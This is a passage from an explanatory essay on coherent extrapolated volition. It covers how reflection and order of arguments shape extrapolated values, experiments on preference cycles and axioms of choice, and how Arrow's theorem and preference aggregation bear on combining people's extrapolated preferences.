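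But her views might depend on each other. If an early argument convinced her that moral intuitions are worthless, it might change her answers to all hundred questions, and then even two end points would have no answers in common. The sceptic in the 2024 LessWrong debate thought something like this was likely, and complained that nobody had given Marcello a concrete answer. Yudkowsky's reply covers what an AI should do if the paths lead to different answers, but not how often that will happen.

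Some defenders of CEV don't mind if extrapolation could lead to several different results. One of them imagined a thousand copies of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who live together in comfort and discuss what an AI should do until a large supermajority supports a plan. The defender agreed that slightly different versions of this set-up might lead to very different futures, but would still be content with one picked at random. That is reasonable if nearly all of the futures are good, but the only people available to judge whether they are have not yet done the reflecting.

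### Approving every step

Stuart Armstrong (2013), in *Mahatma Armstrong*, tells a story about his own values to show why a person's approval of each change as it happens, though reassuring, might not be enough.

Armstrong 1, the present one, wants to be more altruistic and to value other people more. This produces Armstrong 2, who becomes perfectly altruistic toward humans and starts to care more about animals. Armstrong 3 can't see why humans should matter more than animals, so he decides to care equally about all sentient creatures. Armstrong 4 finds sentience hard to define and extends his concern to all living things. Armstrong 5 notices that the line between living and non-living is blurry too, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art. Armstrong 6 thinks there may be beauty in anything and makes himself value everything. Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat each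 other and destroy valuable rocks, so he decides to destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in a world where nothing changes.

Each Armstrong approves of the next one, but the first would be horrified by the last. Approval is not transitive here, just as preference was not transitive in the series of fifty pains. The result therefore depends on how we divide up the path. Armstrong 1 would refuse the whole change if offered it at once, but he could reach the same place in six steps that each looked like an improvement. Armstrong argued that this could happen, not that it would, and that his starting values should therefore take priority if they conflicted badly with the final ones.

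Yudkowsky commented that if he showed the story to a young AI as an example of what not to do, the AI would ask him to identify the first forbidden step and state the general rule against it. Other readers looked for the mistaken step and chose different ones. One blamed the first, because "more altruism" is too vague to be a safe goal. Another blamed the last, because the earlier steps at least had reasons behind them. A third objected to caring equally about all sentient creatures. Nobody in the story points out that one can value everything without valuing everything equally, as a person may like both a pretty rock and a dog and easily choose between them.

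One proposed safeguard is to make a change only if the present person would accept everything it eventually leads to. This would stop Armstrong at the start, but the reader who suggested it admitted that it would also stop a committed racist from ever losing his racism. Another reader imagined an eighteenth-century man who refuses to support rights for black people because rights for women might come next. He would be right about where the argument led, but that wouldn't be a good reason to reject it. This second reader concluded that Armstrong 1 should have no vote on the result until he has gone through all the arguments. However, going through them might already have turned him into Armstrong 7.

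A compromise is to let Armstrong 1 and Armstrong 7 argue, and to accept the new values only if Armstrong 1 is convinced. They would need rules for the argument, since Armstrong 7 might consider hypnosis an acceptable way to convince people. If each can veto methods he finds manipulative, they might have few methods left. Someone could also limit the extrapolation to two or three steps at a time. This would give the present person a better chance of understanding the values he would end up with, but may leave him with errors that later steps would have corrected.

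People discussing self-modification on LessWrong in 2026 suggested trial periods, after which a person returns to her old self and decides whether to make the change permanent. The best length for a trial depends on what could go wrong. A short trial reveals a sudden disaster before it does much damage, but gradual drift over thousands of small changes might only show up in a long one.

### Could anyone take in everything?

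In the two-argument example, the order of the arguments caused the trouble, and order wouldn't matter if a person could take in everything at once. A reader of Armstrong's essay objected that no human brain can hold all the knowledge in the universe, so an AI would have to choose what to tell people and when. Someone might care more about others after hearing a hundred heartwarming stories, and less after a hundred stories of people treating each other badly.

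Philosophers had already found a version of this problem in theories like Railton's, which rely on a fully informed adviser. To choose well between the lives open to her, the adviser would need to know what each is like. In 1994, David Sobel argued that one person might be unable to know what all of these lives are like. Descriptions may not be enough, because some things about a life are hard to appreciate without living it. But living one life can make it impossible to experience another properly. For example, someone who has spent years in a modern city can't find out what it is like to be an Amish farmer who has known no other life.

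Sobel considered making the person forget each life before she starts the next, then giving back all her memories at the end. This would keep the earlier lives from affecting how she experiences the later ones. But he doubted that someone who suddenly remembered so many lives would be a reliable judge of them. She might be overwhelmed or form a different opinion for each life she had lived.

Connie Rosati added in 1995 that what a person can appreciate depends on her character. The temperament that lets someone see the appeal of life in a silent monastery might keep her from seeing the appeal of a life of parties. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be very different from the person she was advising. That person might ask why the adviser's opinion should count as her own.

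An extrapolation could avoid some of this by using many copies of the person, each of whom compares only two lives. Ten lives make 45 pairs, so ninety copies could cover every pair in both orders, whereas a single adviser could live the ten lives in 3,628,800 different orders. If the two copies who compared the same pair disagreed, we could say that the person had no settled preference between them. But no copy would compare all ten lives. One might prefer the monastery to the farm, another the farm to the city, and a third the city to the monastery, and together these preferences would form a cycle.

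Sobel and Rosati's arguments are strongest against extrapolation that requires full information. Fred doesn't need to live every possible life to learn which box contains the diamond, and many useful extrapolations are closer to his case than to Sobel's. But if the extrapolation uses less than full information, someone has to decide how much information is enough and what kind to include.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith emphasized this kind of choice in a 2021 essay on the limits of idealized values. We could improve a person by giving her more facts, more intelligence, more time, or experience of more lives, and each of these could lead her to different values. Carlsmith did not think any procedure was obviously correct. We might ask the person which one she would choose, but her present self and her various improved selves might choose differently. For example, a year of reading alone could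 convince her that solitary study is the best guide to what matters, while a year of debate could convince her that debate is. She would then approve of whichever procedure she had been through. At some point, Carlsmith suggested, she may have to decide what to value instead of discovering it.

CEV settles some of these choices by assuming that people grow up together and by following their wishes about how the extrapolation should proceed. If those wishes also depend on the path, more than one way of continuing may satisfy them.

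### Is path dependence just unfinished reflection?

Two commenters on LessWrong disagreed about this in 2026. One gave the example of beer, which many people dislike at first but learn to enjoy. Someone who learns to like it will be glad she did, and someone who never tries won't miss it. Neither has any reason to change, so which of the two she becomes depends on her history. The commenter added that a person with enough control over her own mind could even give herself a sexual fetish for triangles, decorate her palace with them, and be pleased with the result.

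The other commenter agreed that people's values depend on their paths in practice, but said this happens because people get lost before they reach coherence. How much someone loves heroin at first, for example, is a poor guide to what she will think of it later. The commenter had taken prescribed opioids and thought about them constantly for a month, but the attraction eventually faded, and the drug wasn't even enjoyable on a later occasion. On this view, tastes rest on hidden beliefs about what is good for us, and someone with a taste for triangles would lose it too once she noticed that it was doing nothing for her.

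This commenter also appealed to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. Suppose a person thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, so the odds are 1 to 1. If one piece of evidence triples the odds and another divides them by three, she ends up back at 1 to 1 whichever she sees first. Even if the pieces of evidence are related, the order makes no difference as long as she accounts for the relationship. By this standard, the woman in the two-argument example made a mistake when she accepted P and didn't reconsider it after hearing Q.

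The appeal to Bayes works if P and Q are evidence about the same fact. It is less convincing if they change what she cares about, because Bayes' rule does not determine what she should care about. Heroin is also an easier case than beer, because a heroin user may well learn something that makes her regret her choice, but it is not clear what the beer drinker or the non-drinker has failed to learn.

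Computer models of reflective equilibrium give some idea of what finished reflection could look like. Reflective equilibrium is a method, associated with Nelson Goodman and John Rawls, of adjusting one's principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. In 2021, Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun built a formal model of it. It starts with a set of sentences, the logical relations between them, and the sentences a person initially accepts, called commitments. The program chooses a simple theory that fits the commitments, then revises the commitments to fit the theory better while keeping them fairly close to the initial ones. It repeats these two steps until neither changes anything.

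Andreas Freivogel used this model in 2023 to study whether reflection brings different views closer together. The simulated positions did not all end up the same, but they agreed more after the process than before it.

A much simpler model shows how both can be true. Suppose people answer yes or no to four moral cases, and each answer has a 70 per cent chance of being yes. Only two principles are available, "always yes" and "always no". Each person adopts the principle that fits more of her answers, tossing a coin if there is a tie, and changes the rest of her answers to match. The chance that two people agree on any given case rises from 58 per cent to 66 per cent. But about a quarter of people start with two yeses and two noes, so a coin toss decides their final views on all four cases.

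Fewer end points do not always mean more agreement. If yes and no had been equally likely at the start, the chance of agreement would have stayed at 50 per cent, even though the number of possible sets of answers had fallen from sixteen to two.

Everyone in this model has finished reflecting, in the sense that her principle fits her answers perfectly. This counts against the view that path dependence must disappear when reflection is complete. But the result depends on how the model defines complete reflection, and a more careful reasoner might leave a tie unresolved instead of tossing a coin.

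Extrapolation could also leave too little variety at the end. In the discussion of his essay, Armstrong imagined ten trillion moral starting points that lead to only a thousand end points. It takes about 43 yes-or-no questions to identify a starting point but only ten to identify an end point, so most of what distinguished people at the start must have disappeared. Armstrong thought this would show that the process was flawed, because it would influence the result more than people's original values did. One reader disagreed, because many good methods of solving problems lead from countless starting points to a few solutions. Who is right depends on whether the lost differences were mistakes or things people had reason to care about.

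### A majority of future selves

If an extrapolation has several possible results and they form Condorcet's pattern, choosing the option the person would probably prefer from each pair produces a cycle.

Suppose a woman is choosing between teaching, farming and painting. She will read three books about how to live, and whichever she reads first will permanently shape her values. Each book is equally likely to come first.

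| First book | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book 1 | Teaching | Farming | Painting |
| Book 2 | Farming | Painting | Teaching |
| Book 3 | Painting | Teaching | Farming |

Her possible future selves take the place of the voters. She has a two-thirds chance of preferring teaching to farming, the same chance of preferring farming to painting, and the same chance of preferring painting to teaching.

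A cycle requires at least three selves. With two equally likely selves, a majority on any pair has to be unanimous, and unanimous preferences can't form a cycle if each self is consistent. Three selves don't always produce a cycle. If each were equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings of three options, independently of the others, the chance of a cycle would be 1 in 18.

An AI could avoid the cycle by acting only on preferences that more than two-thirds of her selves share. This is a version of Yudkowsky's advice to act only where there is coherence. With more options, the AI would need a higher threshold. To rule out every possible cycle among twenty careers, it would have to require more than 95 per cent agreement. It might not find that much agreement on most pairs, so it would often not act.

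Averaging how strongly the selves prefer each career would also prevent cycles, as it does with separate people. For example, we could give each self's favorite career 10 points and its least favorite 0, then use that self's preferences over gambles to score the remaining career.

| | Teaching | Farming | Painting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Self 2 | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Self 3 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
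| Total | 15 | 16 | 19 |

Painting comes first, then farming, then teaching. But we could double Self 1's numbers to 20, 12 and 0 without changing its preferences over gambles. The totals would then be 25 for teaching, 22 for farming and 19 for painting, which reverses the ranking. To know which totals to use, we need to know whether Self 1 cares twice as much as we assumed, and we can't learn that from its choices.

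Giving every self the same range from 0 to 10 does not settle this, because each self's numbers still depend on which options we include. Suppose we add mining, which Selves 1 and 2 consider exactly as bad as their least favorite career. Self 3 puts it as far below farming as farming is below painting. Self 3's numbers become 10 for painting, 7.5 for teaching, 5 for farming and 0 for mining. Farming now wins with 21 points to painting's 19, although no self wants to be a miner.

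The three selves share a past, which might make them easier to compare than three strangers. We could look for something they all still care about, such as avoiding a certain kind of pain, and use it as a common unit. This would work only if that preference were equally strong in all three after they read the books.

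## Do people become more consistent when they reflect?

Nobody has carried out a full extrapolation, so we have no direct evidence of how consistent the result would be. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people reconsider a few of their choices, usually alone and within an hour or two.

Such experiments can show whether people regard an inconsistency as a mistake once they see it, and what they change if they do. But the participants compare the same options before and after reflecting, learn almost nothing new about them, and keep the values they came with. The results are therefore evidence about latent inconsistencies, like those of the employer with his IQ scores, but hardly about inconsistencies that new options or considerations would create. Most participants have also been students choosing between small gambles, and someone who readily changes her mind about a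 $10 lottery might be much slower to give up a moral principle.

### How inconsistent are people to begin with?

Fifteen years after May's experiment with marriage partners, Amos Tversky ran the best-known study of cyclic preferences. He offered students five gambles. The riskiest gave a 7 in 24 chance of $5. Each successive gamble raised the chance by 1 in 24 and lowered the prize by 25 cents, ending with an 11 in 24 chance of $4. Tversky drew the chances as slices of a disc, so neighboring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. A student who ignored such small differences would choose the bigger prize whenever she compared neighbors. But she would notice the difference between the first and last gambles and might prefer the better chance of $4, just as the employer ignores small differences in IQ scores but not large ones.

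Tversky tested 18 students and kept the eight who seemed most likely to have cyclic preferences. Each of the eight chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, and Tversky concluded that most of them did.

But the students did not always choose the same gamble from the same pair. Tversky counted a student as preferring whichever gamble she chose more than half the time, and majorities of choices can form a cycle for the same reason that majorities of voters can. If a student had three equally common moods, each with a different one of the three rankings in Condorcet's example, she would choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A, even though her preferences were consistent at every moment.

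In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober proposed a test that allows for rankings that change from moment to moment. A consistent ranking can contain at most two of the three preferences A over B, B over C, and C over A. So if someone's rankings vary but are always consistent, the percentages of the time she makes each of these choices can total at most 200. Someone who makes each choice two-thirds of the time passes the test. If she makes each one 80 per cent of the time, the total is 240, which would mean that her preferences were cyclic at least 40 per cent of the time. The psychologists applied the test to Tversky's data, several later data sets and a new experiment with 18 people. Nearly all the results fit rankings that varied but were always consistent.

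This doesn't prove that cycles are rare. Someone with fixed cyclic preferences who pressed the wrong button a third of the time would also make each of the three choices 67 per cent of the time. Still, the reanalysis removes much of the reason to think that cycles are common in ordinary preferences. If changing moods are the right explanation, what these students showed was closer to variation over time than to incoherence.

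It also complicates the experiments on reflection, most of which ask each question only once. Someone who chose between the options in each of three pairs by tossing a coin would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. If an experimenter showed her the cycle and she tossed again for all three pairs, the cycle would disappear three times out of four, even if she hadn't reflected.

### Arguments for and against an axiom

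In 1974, Paul Slovic and Tversky tested whether people would give up an inconsistency after reading an argument against it. They used a version of a problem that the economist Maurice Allais had devised in the 1950s. In its classic form, a ticket numbered from 1 to 100 determines the prize.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
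| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people choose A over B because A guarantees a million dollars. They also choose D over C because both are unlikely to pay anything and D has a much bigger prize. But A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. If we ignore those tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. According to the sure-thing principle, outcomes that two options share should not affect the choice between them, so anyone who chooses A over B should also choose C over D.

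Choosing A and D does not create a cycle, since someone could rank the gambles A, B, D, C. But no set of values for the three prizes fits both choices. Choosing A implies that an 11 per cent chance of $1 million is worth more than a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, and choosing D implies the opposite. People who choose this way may have a consistent ranking, but we can't use their choices between gambles to measure how strongly they prefer one thing to another.

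Slovic and Tversky had 29 students make the choices, read an argument against the position they had taken, and choose again. Violating the principle was still the most common pattern. However, the sample was tiny and the choices were hypothetical.

Economists in Germany later repeated the experiment with 147 students and real payments. At first 60 students violated the principle, and after reading the arguments 61 did. In between, 32 students had started to follow the principle and 33 had stopped.

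The kind of violation changed more than the number. At first, the violators divided fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its reverse, which corresponds to choosing B and C. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 had Allais's pattern. We would expect some of this shift, since the students read a defence of Allais's pattern but not of its reverse. But the shift suggests that reflection can remove violations that nobody would defend while adding others that people find reasonable.

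### When the rule is your own

Someone who rejects an experimenter's argument for an axiom may not care about the axiom. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, avoided this problem by first asking people which rules they wanted to follow. Their 110 participants, mostly students at Ohio State University, considered six rules for choosing between gambles, illustrated with colored circles. For each rule, they could have their choices made by the rule or choose for themselves. Under the transitivity rule, a participant who chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A in a choice between A and C.

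On average, about 85 per cent wanted a given rule to choose for them, and for transitivity the figure was 83 per cent. To check that people were not just agreeing to everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each rule, such as one that would choose C over A in the same situation. Only about one in ten wanted these.

The participants then chose between gambles that had led people to break the rules in earlier experiments. Those who had selected a rule were no better at following it. They broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had not selected it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Finally, participants saw each case where their choices broke a rule they had selected. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

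| Rule | Conflicts | Changed gambles to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% | 2% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |

The rule about irrelevant alternatives requires someone who chooses an option from three to choose it again when one of the other two is missing. A diner who chooses apple pie over cherry, but switches to cherry when the cafeteria also has blueberry, breaks this rule. Independence, which is closely related to the sure-thing principle, requires someone who prefers one gamble to another to still prefer it when the same third gamble is mixed into both.

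When people resolved a conflict, they usually kept the rule and changed their choice of gambles. They did this for most of the cycles but only about a third of the conflicts with independence.

Participants may have left some conflicts unresolved because they were bored. They left 31 per cent of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise and 40 per cent at their last, although this difference might be due to chance. In another version, choosing for oneself instead of using a rule cost a dollar, so people selected more rules and faced more conflicts. The share of conflicts they left alone rose from 33 to 65 per cent.

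People also changed their gambles to fit the opposite rules, which make no sense, in 20 per cent of conflicts with them. Nobody did so for the opposite of transitivity. But when Nielsen and Rehbeck tested independence again online with 500 people, participants changed their gambles in 31 per cent of conflicts with independence and 31 per cent of conflicts with its opposite. Many of them may have been willing to go along with any rule they had ticked.

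The online participants also took a test of careful reasoning. When those with below-average scores faced a conflict with independence, they changed their gambles in 36 per cent of cases and dropped the rule in 17 per cent. For those with above-average scores, the figures were 27 and 30 per cent. The better reasoners dropped the rule more often, which is the opposite of what we would expect if accepting independence were a sign of clear thinking.

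Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the original laboratory data one rule at a time, adjusting for the fact that some people had contributed many conflicts. They checked whether people changed their gambles more often to fit each rule than to fit its opposite, and found that they reliably did so only for transitivity and the rule about irrelevant alternatives. They then tested the rule about irrelevant alternatives on 451 new participants online, who on average corrected 21 per cent of their violations of the rule and 7 per cent of their violations of its opposite. The difference is real but modest, and many of these participants were probably not paying close attention, since half had said they wanted to follow the opposite rule.

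Bayle and colleagues also warn that in two of the three sets of gambles that tested transitivity, one gamble was clearly better than the others. People who produced a cycle there had probably not been concentrating, which would make the cycle easy to correct. A cycle that came from following a rule like the employer's might be harder to change.

Another limitation is that people revised each conflict separately, and Nielsen and Rehbeck did not check whether one revision caused another conflict. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, C to D, B to D, C to A and D to A. She has two three-way cycles, one among A, B and C and another among A, B and D. If she is shown the first and reverses her preference between A and C, that cycle disappears, but a new one forms among A, C and D, so she still has two. If she had reversed her preference between A and B instead, she would have had none. People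 can therefore resolve a conflict they are shown without becoming more consistent overall.

### Mistakes or intentions?

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) thought in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* that this procedure favored the axioms. An ordinary rule looks especially sensible beside an absurd one. Only people who had selected a rule could revise their violations of it, so the results left out those who had rejected it from the start.

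Herweg and colleagues ran their own experiment, without absurd rules, with 237 people at the University of Bonn. It covered four axioms, including transitivity, and everyone could revise all of their choices. The experiment used gambles where breaking an axiom could spare regret for someone who compares what she won with what the other gamble would have paid. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up both endorsing the axiom and following it, and intentional if she ended up doing neither.

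About 70 per cent of the 240 cases that fit one of these descriptions were intentional. The figure for transitivity was 73 per cent, but it fell to a little under half when Herweg and colleagues counted only people who had endorsed transitivity at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done. Much of the disagreement between the two experiments therefore comes from counting different groups of people.

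The word "intentional" may also be too strong. Someone who had declined an axiom and then broken it could be put in this category just for changing nothing, whereas a violation counted as a mistake only if the person corrected it. In about 70 per cent of the intentional cases, the person had not changed her mind about the axiom. Some of these people had surely thought about it and rejected it, but others may just have wanted to finish.

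Regret does not explain the results very well either. Another 112 people saw the same gambles as plain lists of prizes and chances, which hid what each gamble would have paid when the other one won. If people had been breaking transitivity to avoid regret, they should have done so less often with the lists. But 45 per cent of them produced at least one cycle in two sets of three gambles, compared with 28 per cent of the original participants. Choosing by coin toss would produce at least one cycle 44 per cent of the time. Many participants may have had no strong preference between the gambles, though this doesn't show that anyone chose at random. Someone who hardly cares which of three gambles she gets has little reason to fix a cycle among them, even if she understands it.

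Regret seems to matter more in a survey of 596 Cornell University students about hypothetical retirement investments. The experimenters showed the students where their choices conflicted with the axioms of expected utility theory and broke each axiom into steps small enough to seem obvious. The students' revised choices fit every axiom better except one related to regret. On average, they moved toward independence, unlike the German students who read arguments about Allais's problem. Herweg and colleagues note that the Cornell students did so after seeing their choices between simple and compound gambles side by side. So whether people accept independence seems to depend partly on how it is presented, and anyone extrapolating their preferences would have to choose a way to present it.

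### Conflicts that people cannot see

Participants in these experiments could see their own conflicting choices, but Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman studied inconsistencies that people had no opportunity to notice. In 2012 they gave moral cases in different orders to more than 300 professional philosophers and to larger groups of other people. One case involved diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and another involved pushing someone into the trolley's path to save the five. People who considered the push first tended to judge the diversion more harshly. The order affected the philosophers at least as much as everyone else, and also affected which general moral principles they endorsed afterwards.

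The wish to be consistent may produce this effect. Someone who has just condemned pushing a man to his death feels some pressure to condemn the diversion too, but someone who has just approved of the diversion feels less pressure to approve of the push, because pushing seems so much worse. Each person's judgements might fit together reasonably well and still depend on the order of the cases, as they do for the woman who hears two arguments about family and strangers. Making each person more consistent can therefore increase spread.

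In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether reflection would reduce the effects of order and wording on people's judgments. They required some participants to wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. The cases included trolley problems and one about a disease that threatens 600 people. In the disease case, the same certain outcome sounds attractive when described as saving 200 people and terrible when described as letting 400 die. The delay did not reduce either effect. Philosophers were no less susceptible than other academics, and people who said they were experts on these issues or already had a settled opinion were no less susceptible either.

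The delay was short, so we can't infer much from it about what a year of thought would do. But the philosophers had trained for many years, and that didn't protect them either, probably because each person saw only one order and one wording, so nobody had contradictory answers to notice. A person who saw both descriptions of the disease problem could easily work out that they meant the same thing and settle on one answer. But if she learned that she would have judged the trolley cases differently in another order, she still wouldn't know which judgement to keep.

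The evidence on whether greater intelligence makes preferences more coherent depends on what researchers mean by coherence. In a 2023 essay on the "hot mess" theory of AI, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein had a small group of scientists rank animals, people, organizations and AI models by intelligence or by how coherently they pursued goals. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, though this only measured the scientists' opinions. In a 2026 follow-up, he, Alexander Hägele and others ran AI models on the same tasks many times and measured how much of their error came from variation between runs. Models varied more when they reasoned for longer, and larger models varied less on easy tasks, but not reliably on hard ones. *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes,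 and found that more capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences and that a utility function fit their choices better. Both findings could be true, because a model could give a different answer on each run without its preferences ever forming a cycle. We can't infer from either result what greater intelligence would do to a person's preferences.

### What one round of revision leaves behind

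People seem quite willing to give up a preference cycle when they notice it and have no particular reason to keep it. Bayle and colleagues point out that experiments from the 1960s and 1970s had already suggested this about transitivity. Inconsistencies caused by inattention, passing moods or wording should therefore be among the easier ones for extrapolation to remove. But it has to put the conflicting choices side by side, because thinking harder about one description will not reveal a wording effect that is visible only when two are compared.

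We can't tell from one round of revision whether people would eventually correct the conflicts they at first leave alone. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people corrected about two-thirds of their violations of transitivity. If every round of reflection removed two-thirds of the remaining violations, only 0.4 per cent of the original ones would be left after five rounds. But if people had a reason to keep one violation in ten permanently, they could still correct two-thirds in the first round by fixing 74 per cent of the others, and about 10 per cent would remain after any number of rounds. To distinguish these cases, experimenters would have to bring people back several times and ask each time why they had kept the remaining violations.

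The experiments with Allais's problem suggest that some violations would survive reflection. People who choose A and D can explain why, and many of them know the argument against their choice. The ranking of the fifty pains is more like this problem than like a careless choice between lotteries, because making it consistent would require people to give up something they care about. The employer could become consistent more easily, since he could give small differences in IQ a little weight without giving up anything he cares about.

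If reflection works this way, the inconsistencies that remain will be a biased sample of the original ones. Before the students in Germany read the arguments, their violations went in all directions, as careless errors do. Afterwards, most violations went in the same direction, because the students who kept or adopted them had found the same reasoning persuasive. An extrapolated population might therefore have fewer inconsistencies than the present one, but many people might share the ones that remain.

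## What happens to inconsistency when preferences are aggregated?

Consistent people can form an inconsistent group, as Condorcet's three voters do, but a group can also be more consistent than most of its members. The outcome depends on whether people have the same inconsistencies and how the group combines their preferences.

### Cycles that cancel and cycles that survive

Suppose two people have opposite preference cycles over A, B and C, and a third ranks A first, B second and C third. The table shows which option each person prefers in each pair.

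| | A or B | B or C | A or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A | B | C |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | A | B | A |
| Majority | A | B | A |

The first two people disagree about every pair, so their votes cancel and the third person decides. The group has a consistent ranking even though most of its members don't, but that ranking is just the third person's.

If more than half of a group share a cycle, majority voting gives the group the same cycle whatever everyone else prefers, because those who share it are a majority on every pair. A smaller bloc can also produce a group cycle. In May's experiment with marriage partners, 17 of the 62 students preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Another 21 ranked the candidates A, B, C, so at least 38 students preferred A to B and at least 38 preferred B to C. If 15 of the remaining 24 preferred C to A, the whole group would have had the cycle,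 by 32 votes to 30 on the last pair. In that case, the 45 students outside the bloc would have preferred A to C by 30 votes to 15.

Consistent members make a consistent group more likely. Suppose a very large group votes on three options, and each member settles each pair by tossing a coin. About a quarter of the members will have cycles, and the group has a 25 per cent chance of one. If each member instead picks one of the six possible rankings at random, no member has a cycle, but the group still has about a 9 per cent chance of one.

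### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings, whether majority voting or any other, can always give a consistent result and also meet some modest-looking conditions. He considered a finite number of people who each have a complete and transitive ranking of the same three or more options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) lists the conditions roughly as follows.

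- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a complete and transitive group ranking, possibly with ties.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's preference between two options depends only on people's preferences between those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences the group always shares.

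We can see why these conditions conflict by looking at a group of two people who never rank options as ties. Suppose person 1 ranks the options A, B, C and person 2 ranks them B, C, A. Both prefer B to C, so the group must too. If the group ranks A above B or level with it, it must also rank A above C, which sides with person 1 against person 2. If it ranks B above A, it sides with person 2 against person 1. Either way, one person wins a disagreement, and by the fourth condition that person must win every time the two disagree about that pair in the same way.

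Person 1's power to decide one pair then extends to other pairs. Suppose the group ranks A above C whenever she prefers A to C and person 2 prefers C to A. Let her rank the options B, A, C while he ranks them C, B, A. The group must rank B above A, because both people do, and A above C, because she does. It must therefore rank B above C, although he prefers C to B. If we repeat this for the remaining pairs, we find that she is a dictator.

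Arrow's theorem assumes that each person already has a complete and transitive ranking, so it would still apply after an extrapolation that gave everyone such a ranking. The result does not depend on anyone being confused or badly informed.

Including people with cyclic preferences doesn't help either. The rule would still have to handle every combination in which everyone is consistent, and Arrow proved that no acceptable rule can. Cyclic preferences also make the problem worse. If everyone preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, respecting their unanimous preferences would give the group the same cycle. Even a dictatorship would then fail to produce a consistent ranking, because the dictator's own preferences would be cyclic.

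The fourth of Arrow's conditions is probably the easiest to give up. The Borda count violates it by giving points according to position, such as 2 for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third. The method always produces a ranking, but voters can cheat by placing a strong rival of their favorite last. An extrapolation would be less vulnerable to this, because it works out people's preferences instead of asking them to vote.

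However, the Borda count also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose three people rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. B wins with 7 points to A's 6. If we remove C, which all five people rank below B, A wins by 3 points to 2. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but there is no obvious list of everything that extrapolated people might want.

Another reply to Arrow is that humanity will have only one combination of extrapolated preferences, so a rule needn't work for every possible one. Some economists made a similar reply in the 1950s and 1960s. But Arrow included the first condition because people may have to choose a rule before they know what the preferences are, and anyone who programmed CEV would be in that position.

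It would help if we could predict that people's preferences will be similar in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three bears who share a pot of porridge. Papa bear likes it as hot as possible, Mama bear likes it as cold as possible, and Baby bear likes it warm, then hot, then cold. All three like porridge less the further it is from their favorite temperature. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that if an odd number of voters have preferences like this, majority voting always gives a consistent ranking, with the middle voter's favorite at the top, which for the bears is warm porridge.

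Some political theorists think that discussion can move people's preferences toward this pattern, and some evidence supports them. Growing up together, as CEV assumes people do, might have the same effect. But if the bears also learned to care about lumps, their preferences might no longer fit along a single line.

We could also settle for a less consistent group. Arrow argued that a group's ranking should be transitive so that its choice doesn't depend on the order in which it considers the options. Transitive strict preferences are enough for that, even if ties are not transitive. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that this weaker requirement, with Arrow's other conditions, permits only rule by an oligarchy. The group prefers whatever all the oligarchs strictly prefer, and it never goes against the strict preference of any of them. If the rule treats everyone alike, everyone is an oligarch,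 so a single objector can block any group preference.

### Adding up strengths

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only the order of people's preferences. Arrow ignored how strong the preferences are because he thought it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility to another's. If we set that objection aside, we can work out exactly when inconsistencies cancel.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed a method for ranking options when comparisons between them conflict, as film ratings often do. They start with numbers for how strongly people prefer one option to another, then split these numbers into two parts. In the first part, every preference is the difference between two options' scores on a single scale. The second part consists of preferences that form loops, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, and gives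 no information about which option is best.

To measure the loop among A, B and C, we add up how strongly a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, counting a preference in the other direction as negative. The total is the loop sum. If she has compared every pair of options and the loop sum is zero for every three of them, all her preferences fit on one scale.

Suppose we measure strength by how many dollars someone would pay to swap one option for another.

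| | A over B | B over C | C over A | Loop sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Person 2 | −2 | −2 | −5 | −9 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

Person 1's preferences form a cycle. A trader could take her from C to B to A and back to C, charging $4, $4 and $1 for the swaps, and would make $9 per loop, which is her loop sum. Person 2's preferences form the opposite cycle, and he would lose $9 to a trader who took him around the other way. But on average the two prefer A to B by $1, B to C by $1 and A to C by $2. The group therefore has a consistent ranking, and its preference strengths fit on one scale because the first two add up to the third.

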